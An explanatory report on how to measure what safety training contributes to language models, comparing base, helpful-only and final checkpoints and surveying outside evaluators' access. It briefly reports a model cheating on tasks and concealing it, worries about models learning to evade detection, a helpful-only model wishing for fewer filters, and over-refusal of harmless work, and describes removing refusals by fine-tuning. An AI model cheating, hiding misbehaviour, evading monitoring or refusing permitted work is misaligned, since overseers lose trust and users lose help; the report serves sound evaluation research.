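# Measuring what safety training contributes when base and helpful-only checkpoints are withheld

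## Base, helpful-only and safety-trained versions of a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Safety training is the part of training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave safely. Its contribution is the difference, on some measure of safety, between a model with this training and the same model without it.

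Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. Anyone who has one can run it as a model or train it further. A *base model* is the checkpoint from before the model is trained to act as an assistant. A *helpful-only model* is an assistant that either was never trained against harmful behaviour or was later trained to remove the effects of that training. Public chatbots nearly always use a safety-trained model.

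### The stages of training

The training of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is easy to trace because the developers released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the longest. The model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic papers and code repositories, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. For the larger Olmo 3, producing the base model took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer the user. Given a question, it may answer or write five more questions, as if it were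 continuing an exam paper.

Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team selected for quality and for maths, code and question-answering, and then a run on longer documents. The result is Olmo 3 Base. Despite the name, its training data already includes examples of how an assistant responds. The team deliberately added instructions with answers, and written-out reasoning, to the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later stages. About 1.1% of the mix comes from the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe for training assistants. Tülu 3 included safety prompts, which the Olmo team later reuses, so the base model has probably been trained on some refusals before post-training begins.

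Post-training covers every change to the weights after the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it replies, was trained on about 2.3 million of them. DeepSeek R1, another developer's reasoning model, wrote the answers to the safety prompts, so at this stage Olmo 3 Think largely learns R1's way of declining requests.

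Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, adjusting its weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer always comes from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion; nobody judged the pairs individually. On safety prompts, DPO therefore trains Olmo 3 Think to answer as the larger Qwen model does, whatever that answer is.

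Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with written answers. The model produces a group of G answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a reward r, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

An answer that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. In Olmo 3, a maths answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, code has to pass tests, and another language model scores open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1.

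### Safety training as a share of the mixture

Olmo 3 has no safety stage at the end of this sequence. Safety prompts are mixed with the maths, code and chat prompts in SFT and DPO, and the RL data has no safety category. The percentages here come from dividing the prompt counts that Ettinger and colleagues give. Olmo 3 Instruct is the version that answers without reasoning first.

| Stage | Think (7B), examples | Safety share | Instruct, examples | Safety share |
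|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 | 4.0% | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| DPO | 200,000 | 5.9% | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| RL | 104,869 | no such category | 171,950 | no such category |

Instruct's SFT starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already been trained on about 90,000 safety examples.

Other developers divide safety training among the stages differently. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) says that safety work happens mainly in post-training, through curated safety examples in SFT and through RL with human feedback, AI feedback or safety-specific rewards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety as one environment in the RL of a "teacher" model, with a fixed 5% of the data mixture. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) explains that the developers of Mify-Coder, a small coding model, kept changing the proportion of safety examples during SFT, partly to limit refusals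 of harmless inputs. Some researchers start earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that using safety data in mid-training produces safer base models, and in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train on documents about the model's intended behavior before any alignment fine-tuning.

The measured effect of safety examples can depend heavily on the test. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in an SFT set from 0% to 60% while holding the total number of examples fixed. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its refusals, succeeded much less often once the set included safety examples, but raising the share above 5% brought only modest further improvement. Scores on two tests of the model's values hardly changed with the safety share and depended mostly on what the researchers had done in pretraining.

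A "before safety training" checkpoint is therefore hard to get. The checkpoint before SFT has had little or no safety data, but it has also not been properly trained as an assistant. The checkpoint after SFT has had both kinds of training, and one saved halfway through has had some of each. To get an assistant that differs only in its safety training, the developer has to deliberately repeat the training without the safety examples, at some expense.

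### How developers make a helpful-only model

The idea goes back to Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is too old to show how developers train models today. The paper describes two separate sets of human judgements. In one, crowdworkers compared pairs of replies for helpfulness. In the other, they "red-teamed" the model by writing prompts likely to draw out something harmful, and compared the replies for harm. A preference model learned to predict these choices, and its scores served as the reward in RL. Because the two sets were separate, the researchers could train some models on the helpfulness data alone. These were far easier to red-team than models trained on both sets, which were still very helpful.

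Later that year, Anthropic also used helpful-only models as the starting point for *Constitutional AI* (2022), training them to be harmless with feedback from an AI. A helpful-only checkpoint therefore existed as a step on the way to the finished assistant. In a pipeline like that of Olmo 3, which mixes safety examples with the other training data, producing one would take a separate training run. The term has spread beyond Anthropic. OpenAI, for instance, has used a helpful-only version of its reasoning model o3-mini to study how training on narrow bad behaviour leads to broader misbehaviour.

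A developer can also start from a model that already refuses and train the refusals out. Researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes did this with three models for *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*. They trained the models to comply with harmful prompts, first with SFT and then with RL, and mixed in maths problems to preserve their general abilities. As a control, they ran SFT with the same quantity of harmless data in place of the anti-refusal examples. The control models' compliance with harmful prompts stayed low, so further fine-tuning alone does not explain the loss of refusals.

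Neither route guarantees a model that never refuses. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* also covers existing helpful-only models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude. One of these, the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5, still refused some requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts. Refusals can also appear when harmlessness data is left out. When the researchers fine-tuned open base models only on harmless maths transcripts, the models also learned to follow instructions on other subjects, and some often refused harmful requests, although nothing in that fine-tuning had taught them to.

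Training a model to stop refusing can also have side effects. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes expressed a wish for fewer safety filters, and most of the existing models in the study kept helping with harmful requests even when their instructions told them to refuse. There is no public account of how developers trained most of these models, so an evaluator who receives one may not know whether it resembles the assistant before safety training or is a safety-trained assistant that received further training.

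### Protections outside the weights

Some of the safeguards that keep a deployed model from doing harm are outside its weights. These outer safeguards include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, account checks and monitoring. They also include the system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the user's conversation and can change without changing the weights.

A system prompt can have a large effect on how often a model refuses harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more of these requests when the system prompt included a refusal policy, which the model reasoned about explicitly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a system prompt that adds mitigations "on top of our safety training".

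OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card, which covers a family of voice models, makes the same distinction between training the models to respond safely and checking inputs and outputs at the system level. The voice models can delegate harder work to other OpenAI models, whose own safety training then affects the result. OpenAI ran its evaluations with this delegation in place, so the scores describe the whole product rather than a single set of weights.

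The same caution applies when comparing a bare checkpoint with a finished service. A commercial model queried over the internet usually comes with safeguards outside the model, such as filters, whereas people who download an open-weight model have to add those themselves. A comparison between an unfiltered base model and a filtered product will therefore misattribute the filters' effects to safety training.

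### Unsafe rate, refusal rate and over-refusal

When a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, a model may refuse or give steps that work. It may also respond without refusing or helping the user break in, for example by saying that email accounts hold a lot of private information and that many people choose weak passwords.

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests and gets 70 refusals, 10 replies that give real harmful help and 20 vague replies that do neither. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the model declines, here 70%. The *unsafe rate* is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge marks as giving real harmful help, here 10%. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would give an unsafe rate of 30%, three times the correct figure, because it would count the vague replies as unsafe.

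Published figures go by several names, and the same name can refer to different measurements. An attack success rate is often the share of unsafe responses to prompts designed as attacks, but xAI uses the term for attempts to hijack a model away from its assigned task. xAI's "response rate" on harmful queries measures the model's willingness to respond, which is weaker evidence of whether the response would have helped anyone.

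*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request, such as a user's request for help recovering the password to her own account. The 100 harmful requests can't measure over-refusal, so the evaluator also needs a set of harmless requests, some of which should look a little like the harmful ones.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests tend to rise together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that, relative to the SFT model, the safety teacher became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests during RL and 10.5% worse at complying with harmless ones. The next stage, which the developers call MOPD, reversed about half of the gain in refusals and nearly all of the loss in compliance. An evaluator who had only the checkpoint after RL would have overstated both the benefit and the cost of safety training in the released model.

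The public usually sees only the final version of a model, after every stage of training and often with additional safeguards outside the model. The contribution of safety training is the difference between a version with it and one without it, and the developer keeps the latter private or may never have made it.

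## Choosing the comparison that answers the question

Let U be a model's unsafe rate on some set of harmful requests. The contribution of safety training, D, is

D = U(without safety training) − U(with safety training)

An assistant that gives harmful help 60% of the time without safety training and 4% with it has a D of 56 percentage points. Dividing D by U(without) gives the relative reduction, here 56/60, or about 93%. Both are worth reporting because they can rank models differently. Cutting one model's rate from 60% to 20% gives a D of 40 points and a relative reduction of 67%. Cutting another's from 10% to 1% gives a D of only 9 points but a relative reduction of 90%. D can't exceed U(without), so a small D may only mean that the model gave few unsafe responses without safety training.

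*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of any training stage as the difference between how the final model behaves and how it would have behaved if the developer had skipped that stage and run all the others. A checkpoint saved just before safety training does not meet this definition if other stages followed, because it has not gone through them.

Both values of U have to come from the same measurement. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, write it out for n harmful prompts with K sampled responses to each:

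U = (1 / nK) × Σ h(prompt, response)

Here h is 1 if the judge finds substantive help with the harmful request and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the judge, the prompts and the settings under which the model runs. Qwen3 models, for instance, have a switch that turns written-out reasoning on or off. When Latif and colleagues tested the version with 1.7 billion weights, 31.7% of its final answers were unsafe with reasoning off and 40.8% with it on. The weights were identical, so the nine-point difference did not come from training. The visible reasoning can also contain harmful help when the final answer is a refusal, so the evaluator has to decide which text the judge reads and apply that choice to both models.

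Chance also affects the measured difference. With 200 prompts and one response to each, the 95% margin on the difference between 60% and 4% is about 7 points either way, treating the two sets of responses as independent. A D of 56 is far larger than that margin. If one stage appeared to lower the rate from 6% to 4%, the margin would be about 4 points, twice the size of the apparent effect.

### What each comparison measures

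Subtracting the final model's unsafe rate from the base model's gives the effect of all post-training, which teaches the model to answer questions as well as to refuse. When a base model continues a harmful request instead of answering it, a judge will mark the response as safe because nobody could use it. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by using a later checkpoint as the baseline. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of how safety training changes a model, used an instruction-tuned version of Mistral because the base model did not reliably follow the instruction format. Its "before" model was therefore already an assistant, with whatever safety training its developer had given it.

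Comparing the final model with a helpful-only model comes closest to measuring D. Both can follow instructions, so the difference is what safety training does to a model that can already help. But the comparison is only as good as the helpful-only model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o by filtering safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then training the model against a reward model to answer every query. The filtering produces something like the "without" model in the formula. The reward for answering everything probably pushes U(without) above the rate of an assistant trained neither to refuse nor to answer everything. The estimate of D would then be too large, by an amount that can't be calculated from the two scores.

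*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish evaluation results from before and after they apply safety measures. Its "after" model may include input and output filters. If it does, the difference between the two results includes the effect of the filters as well as that of safety training.

An evaluator with checkpoints from each stage can estimate a stage's effect by subtracting the scores of the checkpoint before it from those of the checkpoint after it. For DPO, for example, the difference is the effect of the whole stage, including any maths and code data. That effect can be zero even when the whole stage was about safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One ended with near-perfect training metrics,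 yet the model refused none of the 16 harmful requests the researchers had held back for testing.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints also measures a stage's effect only at the end of that stage. Later training can reverse the effect, as it did with about half of the Beam teacher's gain in refusals, and Latif and colleagues found that Olmo 3's unsafe rate rises between some stages and falls between others. To measure a stage's effect on the finished model, the developer has to skip that stage and rerun the later ones.

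Zhang and colleagues propose an estimate that requires less computation, using a first-order approximation to trace the effects of a stage's updates through the rest of training. When they compared it with retraining, the estimated and true effects correlated at 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the stage, for a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, and at 0.55 to 0.84 for a classifier of celebrity photographs. The bound on the error grows with the number of training steps after the stage, so it is looser for earlier stages. The method also needs a record of the training run that outsiders don't have, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it works on large models.

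### Why the effects do not add up

Suppose that a researcher could take one base model and make every combination of assistant training and safety training, with these invented unsafe rates:

| | No assistant training | Assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 40% | 60% |
| Safety training | 5% | 4% |

Assistant training on its own raises the rate from 40% to 60%, because the model gets better at giving usable answers, including harmful ones. In a model with safety training, assistant training barely changes the rate.

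The measured effect of safety training depends on the comparison. Adding safety training to the base model lowers the rate from 40% to 5%, a fall of 35 points. Adding it to the assistant lowers the rate from 60% to 4%, a fall of 56 points. Comparing the final model with the base model gives a fall of only 36 points, because assistant training added 20 points before safety training removed 56. The relative reductions are 87.5%, 93.3% and 90%, which are closer together but still measure different things.

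The 21-point gap between 35 and 56 is an interaction, meaning the effect of safety training depends on whether the model has also had assistant training. Better testing would not remove the gap, since the rates in this example are assumed to be exact.

Banks have the same trouble when they explain why this year's forecast of credit losses differs from last year's. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual practice, in which an analyst changes one input at a time, reruns the forecast and attributes the resulting change to that input. The attributed amounts always sum to the total change, but each amount can depend on the order of the steps. Mei and Lin discuss the Shapley value as a remedy, which is an input's average effect over every possible order. For safety training in the table, that average is a removal of (35 + 56) /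 2 = 45.5 points. Assistant training adds 20 points in one order and removes 1 in the other, so its average removal is −9.5 points. The two averages sum to the 36-point difference between base and final.

The average is a fair way to divide the credit, but no two models in the table differ by 45.5 points. A developer who is going to release an assistant in any case should use 56, because an assistant without safety training would have a rate of 60%. The average also requires results for all 2^k combinations of k inputs. A bank can get each result by running a program again, but a language model developer has to train another model, so five ingredients would take 32 models. Mei and Lin add that every combination has to be possible and meaningful, which rules out, for example, preference training without pretraining. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) partly addresses this by averaging only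 over orders in which each ingredient follows the ones it depends on.

So far only the order of the arithmetic has changed, but the order in which the developer runs the training stages can change the 4% itself. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that an earlier stage changes the weights and, where the model learns from its own answers, also changes the training material for the next stage. Running stage A and then stage B therefore doesn't generally produce the same model as running B and then A.

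*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) isolated the effect of dataset order by training on pairs of instruction datasets in both orders, with the same examples, number of steps and random seed. In one pair, putting a particular dataset last raised accuracy on the target task by 7.75 points over shuffling the two together. The paper's method for predicting which order would do better did not work in general.

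Those scores measure task ability. In studies of safety, training order seems to matter less. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports an average harmlessness and helpfulness score of 86.25% when harmlessness training came first and 82.09% when it came last. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open-weight models that carry out tasks with simulated tools. The models were trained with DPO on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in each order, and on both together. In both orders, the models ended up fairly close to those trained on safety alone. Most of the safety gain remained after later helpfulness training, while later safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain.

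Plaut measured the safety gain against his own helpfulness-only versions rather than the released models he started from. The released models had already had safety training, so their scores reflected their developers' decisions.

### Whether safety training keeps pace with capability

Most public evaluations give only the finished model's score. *SSP-Bench* (2026), for instance, reports unsafe rates for the Gemma-3 family of 6.2% for the model with 1 billion weights, 8.6% for 4 billion, 15.6% for 12 billion and 14.5% for 27 billion. Safety training may work less well on the larger models. But those models may also have been much more able to give harmful help before the training, in which case it may have removed more unsafe behavior from them than from the small ones.

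*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, reports a similar result for frontier models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. This is good evidence that the more capable product is no safer on this test, but it doesn't show what safety training did for either one.

Suppose three generations of a model finish with unsafe rates of 10%, 6% and 4%. The table gives two invented histories that would each produce those public scores.

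| Generation | Final rate | Helpful-only rate, history A | Contribution | Helpful-only rate, history B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 30 points (75%) | 40% | 30 points (75%) |
| 2 | 6% | 60% | 54 points (90%) | 22% | 16 points (73%) |
| 3 | 4% | 80% | 76 points (95%) | 12% | 8 points (67%) |

In history A, each new assistant would give more harmful help if it had no safety training, and safety training removes more each time. In history B, the assistants become safer for some other reason, such as cleaner pretraining data, and safety training contributes less in both percentage points and relative terms. Someone who sees only the public scores of 10%, 6% and 4% can't tell which history is true, and more scores of the same kind wouldn't help.

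Even the contribution leaves something out, since the 76 points may have taken ten times as much training as the 54. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint, proposes measuring the effort directly. For a risk r and a model of size N, the burden B is the amount of data or computing that a stated training method needs to bring the model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that

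B_r(N) = a_r × N^α_r

When the exponent α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model's size. Canale estimates that α is 0.60 for protecting classifiers built on Pythia models against adversarial attacks. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the estimate is −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The result for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, was inconclusive. None of these results measures the unsafe rate on harmful requests, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The definition is still useful, but it also requires a starting model that outsiders usually lack.

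### Whether the contribution matters if the final model is safe

A sceptic could reply that users only use the finished model, so if it gives harmful help 4% of the time, it doesn't matter whether an unreleased version would have done so 12% or 80% of the time.

The sceptic is right about the decision whether to deploy. If 4% is too dangerous, the developer shouldn't release the model, even if safety training contributed 76 points. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls an evaluation of the overall system the most faithful way to assess a product's safety. It also recommends testing the underlying model to find out how well the safeguards work.

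However, deployment concerns one fixed model, while other decisions, most clearly forecasts, concern models that don't exist yet or that somebody has altered. Suppose that the helpful-only rate in the next generation reaches 100% in history A and 7% in history B, and that the relative reduction from safety training in each history stays the same as in the latest generation. The new model's final rate would be 5% in history A, a little worse than its predecessor's, and about 2% in history B. Three data points are a poor basis for any forecast, but a forecaster who has only the final scores cannot tell that the two histories differ.

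Developers also have to choose between training methods. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two OpenAI methods. One trains a model to refuse harmful requests. The other, safe-completion, multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a model can earn reward by giving general information or suggesting a safer alternative.

Yuan and colleagues compared the methods in a matched pair of models with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same data apart from the safety data. They also compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in their safety training and in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the matched models were about equally safe, but GPT-5 Thinking was substantially safer than o3. Someone with access only to the products might have credited safe-completion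 with the whole improvement. The two comparisons differed less when human reviewers judged responses on illicit behaviour: safety scores were 0.90 and 0.87 for the matched pair, and 0.90 and 0.85 for the products. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe-completion suits stronger models especially well, but the products differ in too many ways to test for that interaction.

The matched pair partly supports the sceptic. Both methods start from the same model, so U(without) cancels out and the final scores are enough to choose between them. To find out whether either method is worth using, the developer still needs a version with neither. Making one takes computing power and leaves the developer with a model that will help with almost anything, which is a real reason not to do it routinely. But developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise the importance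 of continuously assessing how effective their mitigations are. A low final score doesn't show that the mitigations worked, because the model may have been fairly safe without them.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also undo its safety training by fine-tuning it to stop refusing. Suppose two models both have a 4% rate after safety training, but their helpful-only rates are 12% and 80%. They are equally safe until someone undoes the training. After that, the helpful-only rates are a much better guide to how dangerous the models are than the 4% rate.

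A model's final safety score doesn't show how easily its safety training can be undone. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes experiments in which three models were given safety training with DPO and then fine-tuned further. Mistral had the highest safety score, but Vicuna retained its safety best. Exposure to harmful material before safety training may also matter. *DANGERLENS* (2026) reports that, after the same safety training, models with this earlier exposure had harmful concepts more accessible behind their refusals, on average, than models without it. This is a measure of the models' internals, so finding out whether the difference shows up in their behaviour would require fine-tuning them.

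### Questions, checkpoints and confounders

| Question | Checkpoints needed | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product safe enough to release? | The finished system, with its outer safeguards | Test prompts unlike real requests; safeguards that change after the test |
| What did all post-training change? | Base and final | Base model's failure to follow instructions; safety data in mid-training; outer safeguards on the final model |
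| What does safety training remove from an assistant? | Helpful-only and final | Training to answer everything; leftover refusals; other differences in data |
| What changed during one stage? | The checkpoints just before and after it | Everything else in that stage's data; dependence on earlier stages |
| What does one ingredient do to the finished model? | A matched pair, with all later stages rerun | Chance differences between runs; dependence on the rest of the recipe |
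| Which safety method works better? | Two models trained alike except for the method | Unequal amounts of safety training; results that change with capability |
| Is safety training keeping pace? | Helpful-only and final from each generation | Changes in prompts, judge or helpful-only recipe; unreported training effort |
| What happens if someone undoes the training? | The final model before and after fine-tuning, and a helpful-only model | Strength of the fine-tuning; loss of general ability; earlier exposure to harmful material |

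## Which checkpoints outsiders can obtain, and on what terms

Customers can test the finished version of a frontier model but have no earlier version to compare it with. Government institutes, however, have tested helpful-only versions of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and at least one nonprofit evaluator has used a version of an OpenAI model that presumably had fewer protections. Academics mostly get free or discounted use of the same products as everyone else. Far less is on record about outsiders receiving a current frontier model's base checkpoint, or one from partway through post-training.

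### Government institutes

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have the best-documented access to helpful-only models. CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and NIST announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

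Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave both bodies versions of its models ranging from "completely unprotected" to fully safeguarded, as well as helpful-only variants. OpenAI also gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helpful-only variants to test the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI confirms that both companies provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

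An institute with a helpful-only model and the final model, both running without filters, could calculate D. The testers, however, were looking for ways through the safeguards. A helpful-only model is convenient for that because they can attack the filters without also getting past the model's own refusals. Burges Salmon reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards, which led to fixes, but a list of vulnerabilities doesn't give an unsafe rate for either model.

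Anthropic mentions testers developing attacks against "base models" before moving on to "increasingly sophisticated defenses". Here "base models" probably means assistants without outer safeguards, not models straight from pretraining. An evaluator offered a "base model" should therefore ask which stages of training it has been through.

Outside evaluators who get access to one generation of models may not get access to the next. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that AISI had not tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. A government spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. A missed generation leaves a gap in the data on whether safety training keeps pace with capability, unless the developer keeps the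 helpful-only and final checkpoints and provides them later.

### METR and the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which let METR send prompts to the models while they stayed on OpenAI's computers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

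The post does not define "railfree". The term could mean the final weights without classifiers, or a separate helpful-only model with different weights. In the comments on a 2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, someone who appears to work at METR uses "railfree access" while discussing a model without its restrictions on AI research. That fits the first reading, but it is weak evidence about what OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol.

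The two readings lead to different conclusions from the same scores. Suppose the railfree version gave harmful help far more often than the public product. If the weights were the same, the filters would account for the gap, but if the railfree version was a helpful-only model, much of the gap could come from safety training. Until OpenAI or METR says which it was, nobody can treat this as access to a helpful-only model.

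METR had little need to settle the point because it was testing capability rather than alignment. It considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control in current models. Its main measure is a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes tasks of that length 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of its estimates robust. Even a robust estimate of what the model could do would not have shown what safety training had changed.

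In the evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour, which a comparison of checkpoints could help explain. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection. The same doubt would apply if the rate of bad behaviour fell from one checkpoint to the next. METR adds that ruling out such evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

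METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR says there was an informal understanding that the review was only about confidentiality, and that it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same terms would be a serious obstacle to publishing D, because the unsafe rate of an unreleased model is non-public information and the developer could block this number, one of the two needed to calculate D.

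### Testing with the classifiers off

Evaluators sometimes test a model with its classifiers switched off. This removes the filters but doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps what it learned in safety training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 offer a similar comparison. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the two share the same underlying model, but that only selected US organisations can use Mythos, which can be used for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology.

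The arithmetic shows what such a comparison leaves out. The total difference between an unprotected helpful-only model and a finished product is the sum of two parts:

U(no training, no filters) − U(training, filters)
= [U(no training, no filters) − U(training, no filters)]
+ [U(training, no filters) − U(training, filters)]

The first bracket is D, measured without filters, and the second is the effect of the filters on a safety-trained model. If the rates were, for illustration, 60% for the helpful-only model, 4% for the final weights alone and 1% for the filtered product, the total difference would be 59 points, with 56 from safety training and 3 from the filters. Comparing Mythos with Fable can only estimate the 3 points from the filters. If the two have identical weights, training contributes nothing to the difference between them, however large its effect on the model they share.

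The filters removed 3 of the 4 points of unsafe responses that were left to catch, so the small reduction doesn't show that they are weak. The same filters might remove 40 points if applied to the helpful-only model.

Access with the classifiers off is still worth having, because without it an outsider can't measure even the final weights cleanly. In the forum discussion, a commenter said that Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no access to Fable without the strict classifiers that restrict its use for AI research. A researcher at Forethought reported that Fable blocked ordinary strategy work reasonably often, sometimes perhaps because of the biology filter. These are individual accounts from mid-2026, but they illustrate how someone measuring over-refusal on Fable could easily blame safety training for a block that came from a classifier.

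### The EU's access clause

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to establishing a right to test a helpful-only model. Under Appendix 3.4 of its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, teams that evaluate a model for systemic risk will get access from the developer, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model, "if it exists". They will also get relevant information on the training data and past evaluation results, and enough time to do the work, for which the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

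Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators, whom the developer must bring in alongside its own staff. The developer can do without them if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, or if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already counts as a safe reference. Evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it, and the developer may not store or analyse their test prompts and the model's responses without permission.

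The words "if it exists" limit the clause a good deal, because it doesn't require a developer without a helpful-only model to make one. In that case, the available version with the fewest mitigations might be the final weights without filters, which would let the evaluator measure only the filters. A base model arguably fits the wording too, since it has usually had less safety training than any assistant made from it. But the code doesn't mention base models here, and a developer could reasonably reply that a model that can't follow instructions is a poor choice for testing dangerous capabilities.

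The code also doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels of access, which Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) take up in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. At the first level, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. The second adds partial access to the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it, and the third gives full access to its weights, training data and development documents.

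These levels mostly describe how deeply an evaluator can examine a model. An evaluator could have the third level of access to the final checkpoint and still lack a version without safety training. Fine-tuning access does help, because the evaluator could train the refusals out and use the result as a stand-in for a helpful-only model, though such training can have side effects.

Appendix 3.3 bears more directly on measuring what safety training contributes. It calls for developers to assess how well their mitigations work, and to do so in more depth when the decision to accept a risk depends more on them. Comparing versions with and without safety training would be a natural way to do this, but the code lets developers choose the method. The appendix also applies to systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so an evaluation could satisfy it and still leave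 out most of the harmful requests that ordinary users send.

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The listed signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's page doesn't describe how developers have applied the access clause. METR's access to a railfree model resembles what the clause describes, but METR doesn't attribute that access to the code.

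### Academic researchers and the public

Researchers have been asking for comparable versions of closed models since at least 2023. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from AI companies, 26 studied models the company had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers had that kind of access, while ten used open models and five used an API.

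Their recommendations included access to "model families", sets of models that differ systematically in one respect, such as size or type of fine-tuning. A family that differed only in its safety training would contain the matched pair needed to measure D. They also classify "training snapshots" as a form of access, but do not list them among the core features for a research API.

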